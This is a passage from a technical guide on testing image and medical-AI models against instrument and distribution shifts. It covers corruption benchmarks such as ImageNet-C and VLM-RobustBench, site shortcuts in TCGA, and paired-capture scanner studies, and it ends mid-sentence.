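Patients and treatments also changed over these years, but grouping the codes does not correct for those changes, so most of the random forest's drop in performance probably came from the change in codes. Grouping also left fewer gaps in the data, which may have helped. Grouping the codes automatically by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

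Gradual change in health records can be much milder. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* examined tasks on which performance visibly declined over time. After five to nine years, the average loss of AUC was 7% for a simple count-based model and 3% for a large pretrained one.

### Traces of the instrument in embeddings

Many of these changes are too subtle for people to notice in a photograph, but they can still affect its embedding. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 image encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings. They processed images in different ways and, keeping the encoders fixed, trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the embedding alone.

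The clearest traces were in vision-language encoders, which learn to match images with captions. On ImageNet photographs, classifiers using their embeddings could identify the JPEG setting, the amount of sharpening and the amount of resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% for the six JPEG settings and 33% for the amounts of sharpening and resizing. The resizing method was harder to identify, but classifiers using the best encoders scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

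Testing whether encoders can identify the camera requires more care, because people use different cameras for different subjects. If most bird photographs come from one make, a classifier can guess the make by recognising birds. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each image, which left too little visible for encoders to recognise the subject. They also ensured that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and the test data. With nine makes of camera, random guessing would give 11% accuracy. Every vision-language encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%.

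They also checked which photographs had similar embeddings, this time using whole images. For one version of CLIP, a vision-language encoder from OpenAI, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same class of camera (smartphone or other). For five other encoders, the figure was between 53% and 59%. If both classes are equally common, chance would give 50%. Some of the excess may come from the subjects, since people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras.

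To find out whether the traces affect predictions, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the label of the training images with the most similar embeddings. They varied how the processing of the training images related to their labels. Suppose the test image is a dog saved at JPEG quality 75. As a simplified illustration, say that two embeddings are 1 apart if the animals differ, plus another 0.3 if the JPEG qualities differ:

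| Training images | Distance to dogs | Distance to other animals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at quality 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All at quality 95 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Dogs at 75, other animals at 95 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Dogs at 95, other animals at 75 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |

Real embeddings vary around such values, so a smaller difference means more mistakes. In the experiments, accuracy likewise rose when processing agreed with the label and fell when it disagreed. When all training images had a different setting from the test image, or each had a random one, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the resizing method mostly made no significant difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, and self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels from heavily altered images,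 were the least. Adding colour changes and blur to the training of a vision-language encoder also weakened the traces.

The third and fourth rows are extreme cases, which Ramos and colleagues created by building a separate training set for each test image. But these cases show a weakness of the usual robustness test, which resembles the second row. If every test image is altered in the same way, a model can pass even though its embeddings carry a strong trace of the processing.

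The effect also occurs with real cameras. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with another digital camera, usually an older one. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching photograph of the same object or scene among other pictures. All the encoders did worse when the non-matching pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. At least one fell from near-perfect results to below 85%.

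### When a trace does harm

A model can encode the make of the camera and still base its predictions on the lesions in the eye. The risk that it relies on the camera instead is greater when instrument and label are correlated in the training data. The model can then predict the label from the instrument, much as the model in the earlier example used grass to recognise cows, and held-out accuracy won't reveal it.

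In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data, the institution that supplied a slide can reveal the type of cancer. Dehkharghanian, Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, counted 141 contributing institutions, 57 of which had sent only one type of cancer. A model that recognises one of these 57 can infer the cancer type without examining the tumour. Such recognition is feasible. Using embeddings from a network trained to classify cancers, they identified with 86% accuracy which of the 24 largest contributors a slide came from. TCGA's site codes are tied even more closely to the disease, because each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer.

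Howard and colleagues measured how much this kind of association inflates test results. They trained models to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, each within a single type of cancer. They compared results when slides from the same site could appear in both the training and the test data with results when each site's slides were confined to one or the other. Separating the sites lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average.

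The loss depended heavily on what the model was predicting. For the grade of head and neck tumours, which pathologists judge from the slide, there was no difference. For the genetic ancestry of breast-cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Ancestry varies between hospitals because they serve different populations. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast-cancer patients had African ancestry, and models trained on its slides more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. That comparison used only 20 patients, 3 of them with European ancestry.

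Genetic data from TCGA show a similar pattern. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026) classified 33 types of cancer by gene activity. Separating the site codes lowered balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across cancer types, from 94.7% to 92.0%. Almost all of the loss came from colon and rectal cancer, which are biologically very similar, and a shortcut matters most where real differences are hard to detect. The share of cancers that the model identified fell from 68% to 33% for rectal cancer and from 85% to 58% for colon cancer.

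Some of this loss may have other causes. One code covered 44% of the rectal tumours, so holding it out removed much of the training data too. The split by code could also mislead the model, because a hospital that sent both cancers has two codes. Its colon tumours might be in the training data and its rectal tumours in the test data. Any trace of that hospital would then point to the wrong cancer, as in the last row of the table with the dogs.

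When instrument and label are so closely linked, it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *HistoAtlas* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variation in its measurements of TCGA slides to the source site, but part of that is variation between types of cancer. Within individual types, the share ranged from 2.7% to 29.1%. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) used embeddings from five foundation models to predict whether tumours had many mutations. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 across all patients but 0.60 to 0.69 among patients with the same site code. These patients also share a type of cancer, so the comparison removes legitimate information along with the shortcut. Sites also differ in their patients, not just their equipment.

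### An example inventory

The table below is an example inventory for the retinal clinic. Developers can fill in the middle column from camera settings, the information stored in image files, software release notes and the clinic's purchasing plans. They should also check how each component relates to the label in their training data. If one camera took most of the photographs of diseased eyes, the model may have learnt to recognise that camera, which deserves attention before anything else in the table.

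Changes in software are easy to reproduce because they require no new photographs. *RobustMQ* (2023), for example, tests models with three decoders and seven resizing methods. A new camera changes several components at once, so a model that passes a separate test for each one may still fail with the new camera.

| Component | Likely change | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | The lamp ages or staff change its brightness | Photograph a model eye at several flash settings |
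| Lens | Dust, poor focus or a wider field of view | Blur stored images; take new photographs for a wider field |
| Sensor and gain | More noise in dim photographs | Photograph a model eye at several ISO settings |
| Colour processing | An update changes the white balance or colour table | Process the same raw files with the old and new versions |
| Sharpening | An update makes edges stronger | Apply the sharpening formula with α = 2 and α = 4 |
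| Compression | The archive switches to smaller files | Save images again at JPEG qualities 95, 85 and 75 |
| Decoding and resizing | Developers switch to another software library | Run the same files through each library and resizing method |
| Patient records | A new system renames fields or changes units | Export the same patients' records from both systems |
| Whole camera | The clinic buys another make | Photograph the same eyes with both cameras on the same day |

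## Testing with simulated corruption

Developers can test a model against many of the changes in the inventory without a new camera, by altering photographs whose labels they already know and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Many of these tests follow the design of ImageNet-C.

### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote 15 functions that each damage a photograph in one way, and applied them to ImageNet's standard test images. The functions belong to four families:

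| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 functions has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged copies of every photograph. Some functions are partly random, so the fog, for example, varies from picture to picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the copies as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage.

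Pixelation imitates a low-resolution picture that someone has enlarged. YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code, computes it in two steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a fraction c of its width and height. Each new pixel is the average of the old pixels it covers.
2. Enlarge the result to the original size without smoothing, so that each pixel of the small picture becomes a block of uniform colour.

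At the highest severity, c is 0.25, so a picture 224 pixels wide shrinks to 56 pixels and every 4 × 4 block of the original becomes a single colour. Small details fade into their surroundings. Suppose a retinal photograph has a dark spot of 2 × 2 pixels with brightness 80 on a background of 160. If the spot lies within one block, the whole block gets the average brightness, (4 × 80 + 12 × 160)/16 = 140, which reduces the spot's contrast with the background from 80 levels to 20.

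These are the settings in YAMLE for five of the corruptions, at the usual size of ImageNet pictures:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation: fraction c | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation, where 1 is the full brightness range | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise: average photons in a white pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
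| JPEG quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Contrast: share that remains | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Even the mildest settings in ImageNet-C are harsh. Its simulated shot noise gives a white pixel a typical error of 13% at the mildest setting (60 photons) and 58% at the most severe (3 photons). Its mildest JPEG setting is quality 25, while the inventory for the retinal clinic ranges from 95 down to 75. A model could therefore do badly on ImageNet-C and still cope with everything a well-run clinic does to its files.

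### The corruption error

To score a model on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severities, E₁ to E₅. They divide the total by the same sum for a reference model, R₁ to R₅:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅).

Dividing by the reference model's error makes corruptions more comparable, because fog, for example, usually obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. The reference is AlexNet, an early image network. Suppose a model has error rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on some corruption, and AlexNet has 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The rates sum to 2.5 for the model and 3.95 for AlexNet, so the corruption error is 2.5/3.95, or about 63%. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better.

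A model can get a good mCE by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. If the clean errors in the example are 0.2 and 0.4, the relative corruption error is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.95 − 2.0), or 77%. By this measure there had been little progress. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, with an mCE of 76.7% compared with AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE was 105%, which means that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

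In one comparison, choosing the model with the higher held-out accuracy would have meant choosing the one that did worse on corrupted images. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (73.4% against 76.7%).

An average over 15 corruptions can hide a serious weakness. VGG-19, another older network, had an mCE of 88.9%, but its corruption error was 68% for brightness and 102% for pixelation. It therefore did worse than AlexNet on pixelated images, even though it was far more accurate on clean ones. Adding up the error rates across severities also loses information. A model with an error rate of 0.5 at every severity has the same total as the model in the example, but it makes many more mistakes on mildly damaged images, which are probably the most common in a clinic.

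The mCE also gives every corruption the same weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions that occur in practice, weighted by how often they occur. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the mCE and never occur in an eye clinic. (A score from a single training run also leaves out the differences between seeds, which can be large on ImageNet-C.)

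### Building a suite for one instrument

A clinic can keep the design of ImageNet-C and take the corruptions from its own inventory.

Developers should base the severity of each simulated corruption on measurements from real devices. To measure noise, staff can photograph a model eye repeatedly and calculate how much each pixel varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 brightness levels (out of 255) on the old camera and 5 on a new one. The stored photographs already contain the old camera's noise, and the variances of independent noise add up, so developers should add noise with a standard deviation of √(5² − 2²), or about 4.6. ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 levels, which would greatly overstate the new camera's noise. Noise depends on brightness, so staff should repeat the measurement for dark and bright areas.

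The order of the steps matters too. Applying the sharpening formula with α = 2 and a three-pixel average to a row of pixels multiplies the standard deviation of any independent noise already added by 1.7, while noise added after sharpening keeps its original strength. Most cameras sharpen after the noise has entered, so a realistic test adds noise before sharpening. Developers should also corrupt the full-size file rather than the resized input, because a blur 3 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide shrinks to a third of a pixel when software reduces the picture to 224 pixels.

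People must still be able to label the damaged images. To check this, developers can mix damaged and clean photographs, give them to graders who haven't seen the originals, and measure how often the graders agree with the known labels for each type. If agreement is 92% on clean images and 91% on damaged ones, the severity is reasonable. If agreement on damaged images drops to 70%, the corruption has probably removed the signs of disease, and the correct model output is a request for another photograph.

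Developers should use some corruptions only in the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that researchers who fit a model to the test corruptions will overestimate its robustness, and training on similar corruptions raises the same problem. They supply four extra corruptions for development, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation. The clinic's developers could use noise, blur and compression during development, and save sharpening and white balance for the final test.

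Finally, all candidate models should see exactly the same damaged copies. Otherwise one model may get an easier set of random noise than another.

### How current vision-language models fare

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them with published weights, from four families and with 4 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The benchmark has 133 conditions: 42 alterations at three severities each, and 7 that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture. Each image had a fixed random seed, so every model received the same altered copies.

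The models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. The 869 questions from MMBench depend heavily on the picture, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro ask for professional knowledge and reasoning. The main comparison covers the nine models that answered directly, without reasoning at length first. They got 85% to 91% right on MMBench with clean pictures. Most mild alterations hardly affected them, but a few alterations did a lot of damage. The table shows how many percentage points each family lost on MMBench:

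| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement, high severity | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic stretching, high | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur, high | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Pixelation, high | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise, high | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur, low | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |

By contrast, JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models handle changes in colour and noise fairly well but are fragile when something disturbs a picture's spatial structure. They suggest this is because most such models cut a picture into small patches and process each as a unit.

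The result for enlargement needs caution because making a picture six times as wide doesn't discard any information by itself. The damage probably depends on how the software then fits the picture to the model's input. The result is still useful because a developer could change the resizing step in a pipeline without expecting any effect.

The ResNet-50 models had to choose among 1,000 classes, so their fall to about 20% accuracy is not directly comparable with the smaller losses from pixelation. When Saxena and colleagues asked the MMBench questions without pictures, accuracy was on average 46.7 points lower than with clean pictures, which still left about four in ten answers correct. InternVL3.5's 13-point loss from pixelation is therefore more than a quarter of the benefit of having a picture.

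Some of the measured losses may not be errors of perception. Mirroring the pictures lowered scores by 6.9 points on average, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. If a question asks which object is on the left, or what colour something is, these alterations change the correct answer. This is one reason to have people label the altered images first.

More severe corruption did not always cause a larger loss. Glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and blurs the result, lowered InternVL3.5's score by 9.8 points at low severity but only 7.1 at high, perhaps because the stronger blur smooths over the shuffled pixels. The loss shrank at some step between low and high severity in 30% of the sequences on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues attribute these reversals to the models, because the alterations were the same each time. But a difference of one question counts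 as a reversal, so a different sample of questions could easily remove many of them. The reversal for glass blur is more convincing because it appears in the averages over all nine models on both sets of questions. Developers should test the mild settings too, because a model that passes the most severe one may still fail at a milder one.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Within a family, having ten times as many parameters reduced the average loss of accuracy on MMBench by 0.4 to 1.4 points, estimated from two or three models per family. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen models lost more than the smaller ones. Model family seems to matter more than size. The Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the conditions, while the InternVL model with 14 billion did so in 9.0%.

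Reasoning at length didn't make the models more robust to corruption either. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before it answers scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly. But corruption lowered the reasoning version's score by as much as 23.1 points, and the direct version's by at most 9.0. The reasoning version probably made better use of the clean pictures, so corrupting them lowered its score more.

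Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, compared a wider range of sizes and included commercial models. They gave seven models chemistry and mathematics questions with pictures that they had blurred, rotated, cropped or reduced in contrast, each at four severities. These are results for the easier set of chemistry questions:

| Model | Clean pictures | Average over altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
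| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| ChemVLM-8B, specialised in chemistry | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% |

InternVL and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate on clean pictures, but on altered pictures GPT-4.1 lost 4.9 points and InternVL only 1.1. InternVL was also as accurate on altered pictures as a Qwen model with nine times as many parameters. But when Rehman and Shafique cut away increasingly large parts of each picture from one side, the Qwen model averaged 71.3% and InternVL 42.8%. The apparent effect of model size therefore depends on the type of corruption.

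Most of these percentages fit a test of only 94 questions, so InternVL's loss amounts to about one question. The harder chemistry set seems to have had 46 questions, and no model scored above 22% on it with clean images. Guessing would average 25% on four-option questions. Several models scored higher with damaged images than with clean ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with clean images but 13.6% when parts of the images were missing, which suggests a problem with how its answers were formatted or marked. Rehman and Shafique repeated the test with the same result but did not determine the cause. A corruption test reveals little about a model that does poorly on clean images.

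A model can also seem robust because it hardly uses the picture. LLaVA-NeXT, the seventh model, scored 39.4% on the easier chemistry questions with both clean and altered pictures, and 32.4% in mathematics with both. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, having pictures raised the smallest Qwen model's score on MMMU-Pro by only 7 points, and corruption slightly raised its average score. Asking the questions without pictures is an easy way to find such cases.

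Many developers compress models so that they can run on phones and other small devices. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its parameters stored at 4 bits each instead of 16, with the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2. On 100 images that both had answered correctly, each model got three wrong after one level of Gaussian blur was added. With so few images, the true loss could be from 0 to 7 percentage points for either model, so the test can't rule out an important difference between them.

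Erol also ran the Qwen model at 16 bits, and it got 97 images right both before and after blurring. The 4-bit version had the same score on the blurred images. It scored 100% on the clean ones because Erol had chosen images that it got right. The experiment therefore gives little support to Erol's interpretation that compression to 4 bits makes a model more sensitive to blur. A smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell from 81% to 77% after blurring.

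None of these studies tested the strongest models available by late 2026, but they do show that a model can score high on clean pictures and still lose a lot of accuracy from a few particular changes.

### Whether the results carry over to real changes

The main objection to tests with simulated corruption is that they damage finished pictures. If software darkens a photograph to a tenth of its brightness, its 256 brightness levels shrink to about 26, but the picture stays sharp and gains hardly any noise. If a camera receives a tenth of the light, photon noise becomes about three times as strong relative to the signal. The camera then smooths, sharpens and compresses this noisy signal. Some detail never reaches the file, and software can't determine from a well-lit photograph exactly which detail a particular camera would have lost.

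Robustness to simulated damage may therefore not carry over to natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Like Miller and colleagues, they first fitted a line that predicts accuracy on new data from standard accuracy, using 78 ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy the line predicts. If the line predicts 65% and the model gets 67%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

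This measure separates robustness from general quality. Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness to corruption also had it on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. The correlation was only 0.24, so robustness to corruption accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Comparisons with other natural datasets gave similar results. Many methods that improved accuracy on corrupted images brought little or no improvement on the natural datasets.

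This result is less discouraging than it looks for someone who plans to change cameras. ImageNetV2 changes which photographs are in the test, and none of the natural datasets isolates a change of instrument. There is no particular reason to expect a method that helps with blur to help with a fresh sample of ordinary photographs. There was also little effective robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, even the best on ImageNetV2 were only about 2 points above the line, and small measurement errors can hide a correlation within such a narrow range.

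The evidence for simulated tests is more favourable when the real change resembles the simulated one. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, 2021) compared the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C with a benchmark of real blur, and found that robustness to the artificial blurs correlated with robustness to the real ones. This comparison covers only blur, so it doesn't show that simulated noise or colour changes predict robustness to real ones equally well.

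Taori and colleagues also allow that individual corruptions may be useful even if the average over many is not. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with some natural shifts than other corruptions did. But no corruption was a consistent predictor, and models trained with these two gained little effective robustness on the natural datasets. Such a correlation can help developers choose between existing models even if it does not help them train a better one.

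They found one case where robustness to artificial changes did carry over. Models trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors were also steadier across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset. But these models were less accurate overall. For ResNet-50, such training reduced accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points compared with ordinary training. Developers should therefore check accuracy on shifted data as well as effective robustness.

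Developers can exactly reproduce changes that happen after capture, such as a new compression setting or decoder, from the stored originals, so the objection about finished pictures does not apply to them. For changes inside the camera, developers with raw files can get closer to the real process by adding noise to the sensor data and then running the camera's own processing.

For everything else, a simulated test is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. It can also show how much change a model tolerates, because software can vary one property in small steps while keeping the rest of the picture the same. Suppose the retinal model loses less than one point of accuracy until the total noise reaches a standard deviation of 8 levels. If the clinic is considering a camera with noise of 12 levels, it knows before buying that the model may need work. At 5 levels, noise alone is unlikely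 to cause trouble, but the camera's colours, sharpness and field of view may still differ in ways that only real photographs will show.

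## Testing with real changes of instrument

Recordings from a real new instrument contain all of its changes at once, including any the developers failed to list. To test with real instruments, developers can break down the test score by instrument, keep all of one instrument's recordings out of training, or record the same objects with several instruments.

### What each design can prove

Breaking down the score by instrument takes almost no extra work, because the held-out test already contains the recordings. For the retinal model, developers would report accuracy separately for each of the four familiar cameras, which would reveal any camera on which the model does badly. But the estimate is less precise for a rarely used camera. If a camera took 2% of 10,000 test photographs, the model's accuracy on it is estimated from 200 photographs. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 percentage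 points, compared with 0.2 for the whole test. The breakdown also gives little information about how the model would do on a fifth camera, because the model has learnt from all four of the others.

Developers with photographs from four cameras can simulate the arrival of a fifth by training on three and testing on the fourth, leaving out a different camera each time. This gives only four results, a small sample of cameras no matter how many photographs each one took. Suppose accuracy on the omitted camera is 93%, 91%, 90% and 70%. The average is 86%, but a clinic that buys a fifth camera could again get about 70%.

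Both designs compare photographs of different patients. If one camera belongs to a specialist clinic, a low score on its photographs may come from difficult cases. Paired capture, in which two or more instruments record the same object, removes this problem. It also needs fewer patients. Suppose a clinic photographs 200 eyes with both the old and the new camera, and the model's answers are as follows:

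| | Right on new camera | Wrong on new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Right on old camera | 180 | 12 |
| Wrong on old camera | 3 | 5 |

Accuracy falls from 96% to 91.5%. If these figures came from two separate groups of 200 patients, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. When the results are paired, the test uses only the 15 eyes on which they differ, and chance would split those at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 about 3.5% of the time.

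Developers can use paired capture without labels to measure how often the model changes its answer, but they need labels to measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Paired capture also misses differences that arise before the recording, such as a different stain or mix of patients. The two recordings in a pair must differ only in the instrument. A camera's flash makes the pupil shrink, so the second photograph of an eye may be darker whichever camera takes it. Staff should therefore alternate which camera goes first.

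### What changes along with a hospital or a camera trap

Most public tests hold out a whole site. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with realistic shifts, including the tissue slides and wildlife photographs for which Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy.

The tissue dataset, Camelyon17, has ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained models on slides from three hospitals, used the fourth to choose the training settings, and used the fifth for the final test. Over ten random seeds, accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

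These figures don't isolate the effect of the scanner. According to *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019), three of the hospitals used one type of scanner and the other two each used a different one, so a comparison across scanners is also a comparison across hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main difference between the hospitals. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) shows that the mix of cancer stages among patients also varies between hospitals, and that this affects the shape of the cells. A developer could separate some of these causes by training on two of the hospitals that share a type of scanner and testing on the third. Any loss of accuracy would have to come from something other than the type of scanner.

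The choice of test data also affects the size of the drop. The 93.2% comes from patches of the same 30 slides that the models had trained on, so it is probably too high. Koh and colleagues also chose the fifth hospital for the final test because its patches looked the most distinctive, so a typical new hospital might cause a smaller loss, as the fourth did. But results at the fourth hospital poorly predicted results at the fifth. Across the ten seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points at the fourth hospital and 6.4 at the fifth, and Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to use the training and validation data to pick the good runs.

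The wildlife dataset iWildCam holds out camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. The models learned from 243 traps and had to recognise animals in pictures from 48 others. Switching traps is mostly a change of place rather than of instrument. Koh and colleagues list differences in lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals. A model can therefore learn the background instead of the animal, like the one that recognised cows by the grass.

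The size of the loss depends on which score is used. Average accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar traps to 71.6% on new ones. The macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 (out of 100). Rare animals barely affect average accuracy, but ecologists often care about them most. Some of the variation in macro F1 comes from differences in which species each set of traps recorded, not from the cameras.

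A new site's recordings may also be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts ears of wheat, which will do worse in regions where farmers plant more densely, even if it has trained there. They therefore recommend comparing a model trained on data from the new site with one that wasn't, using the same test images. For Camelyon17, they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine, and accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. A single slide from the new hospital was enough to recover much of the original loss, so most of that loss can't come from slides that are impossible to read.

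### Experiments that compare scanners

Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, came closer to isolating the scanner. Pathologists count dividing cells, called mitotic figures, to judge how aggressive a breast cancer is. The tumour samples all came from one Dutch hospital and had a standard stain. Each scanner recorded 50 cases, and experts had marked the mitotic figures in the images from three of the scanners. Aubreville trained a detector on images from one scanner at a time, with five runs per scanner, and tested it on ten images from every scanner. The table shows the average F1 scores. Its last row is for detectors trained on TUPAC, an older dataset with images from two sources.

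| Training data | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Aperio CS2 | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.433 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.574 | 0.721 |
| TUPAC | 0.553 | 0.613 | 0.404 |

F1 averaged 0.683 when detectors were trained and tested on images from the same scanner, and 0.359 when they were trained on images from one other scanner. (The second figure is the average of the six results, though the paper's abstract gives 0.325.) The detectors in each column were tested on the same images, so difficult images can't explain the differences between them.

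The losses were uneven. The detector trained on Hamamatsu XR images almost failed on the Aperio scanner, scoring 0.138, while the one trained on Hamamatsu S360 images scored 0.574 there. The XR detector did little better on the S360, scoring 0.190, even though Hamamatsu makes both scanners. A clinic therefore can't assume that a new scanner model from its usual supplier is a small change.

The scanners recorded different patients, so this isn't paired capture. Patients from one hospital should be fairly similar. With ten test images per scanner, a few unusual tumours could still shift a score noticeably, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of nearly half.

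Aubreville also tested whether developers could predict the loss without labels. The method trains a second classifier to identify which scanner an image came from, using the detector's internal features. If its error is ε, the distance between the scanners is 1 − 2ε, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1 when it is always right. The average distance was 0.82, so the features clearly differed by scanner. But the correlation between distance and F1 was only 0.039. The XR and S360 were the closest pair for the XR detector, at 0.567, yet its F1 on the S360 was 0.190. The distance measures how well the features identify the scanner, including features that hardly affect the detector's output. A large distance is a reason to run a test with labels, but developers can't safely skip that test when the distance is small.

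Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared three types of medical imaging in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*. They divided each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer and trained a separate model on each part, with ten random seeds. When they tested each model on scans from manufacturers it had not been trained on, the AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

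This order may arise because MRI operators can choose settings such as echo time, repetition time and flip angle, which change the contrast between tissues. CT settings are more standardised, according to Guo and colleagues. But the ranking depends on very few results. Most of the MRI figure comes from one prostate model, trained on Siemens scans, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about the same as guessing. Without that model, the average loss for MRI would be 0.034, less than for X-ray. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset, in which the loss was 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other.

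These losses also mix the effect of the scanner with the difficulty of the test images. The model trained on the other manufacturers' prostate scans scored only 0.692 on new scans of the same kind, so those scans were harder. The Siemens model scored 0.187 lower than that model, a smaller gap than its original loss of 0.286. In breast MRI, a model trained on Siemens scans seemed to gain 0.005 when tested on GE scans. But it scored 0.796 on those scans, while the model trained on GE scans scored 0.836, so the apparent gain becomes a loss of 0.040. The runs varied too much for either difference to be reliable.

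### The same slides on several scanners

Microscope slides suit paired capture because they stay still and can be scanned repeatedly without harm, whereas repeating an X-ray or CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and aligned the images by computer. They took ten square regions, each 0.8 mm wide, from every slide, giving 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images.

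They first compared the colours and embeddings of the images without using the pairs. The values from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners seemed hardly to differ. Then they subtracted each region's values on the Leica Aperio AT2 from its values on the other scanners. This separated the embeddings clearly by scanner, and the colours too for all but one scanner. The large variation in tissue from place to place had hidden the scanners' effect.

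To test a model, Ryu and colleagues gave it the same region from two scanners and measured how well its answers agreed. Their model marks each pixel as cancer, the supporting tissue around the cancer, or background. They used the Dice score, which for two marked areas is

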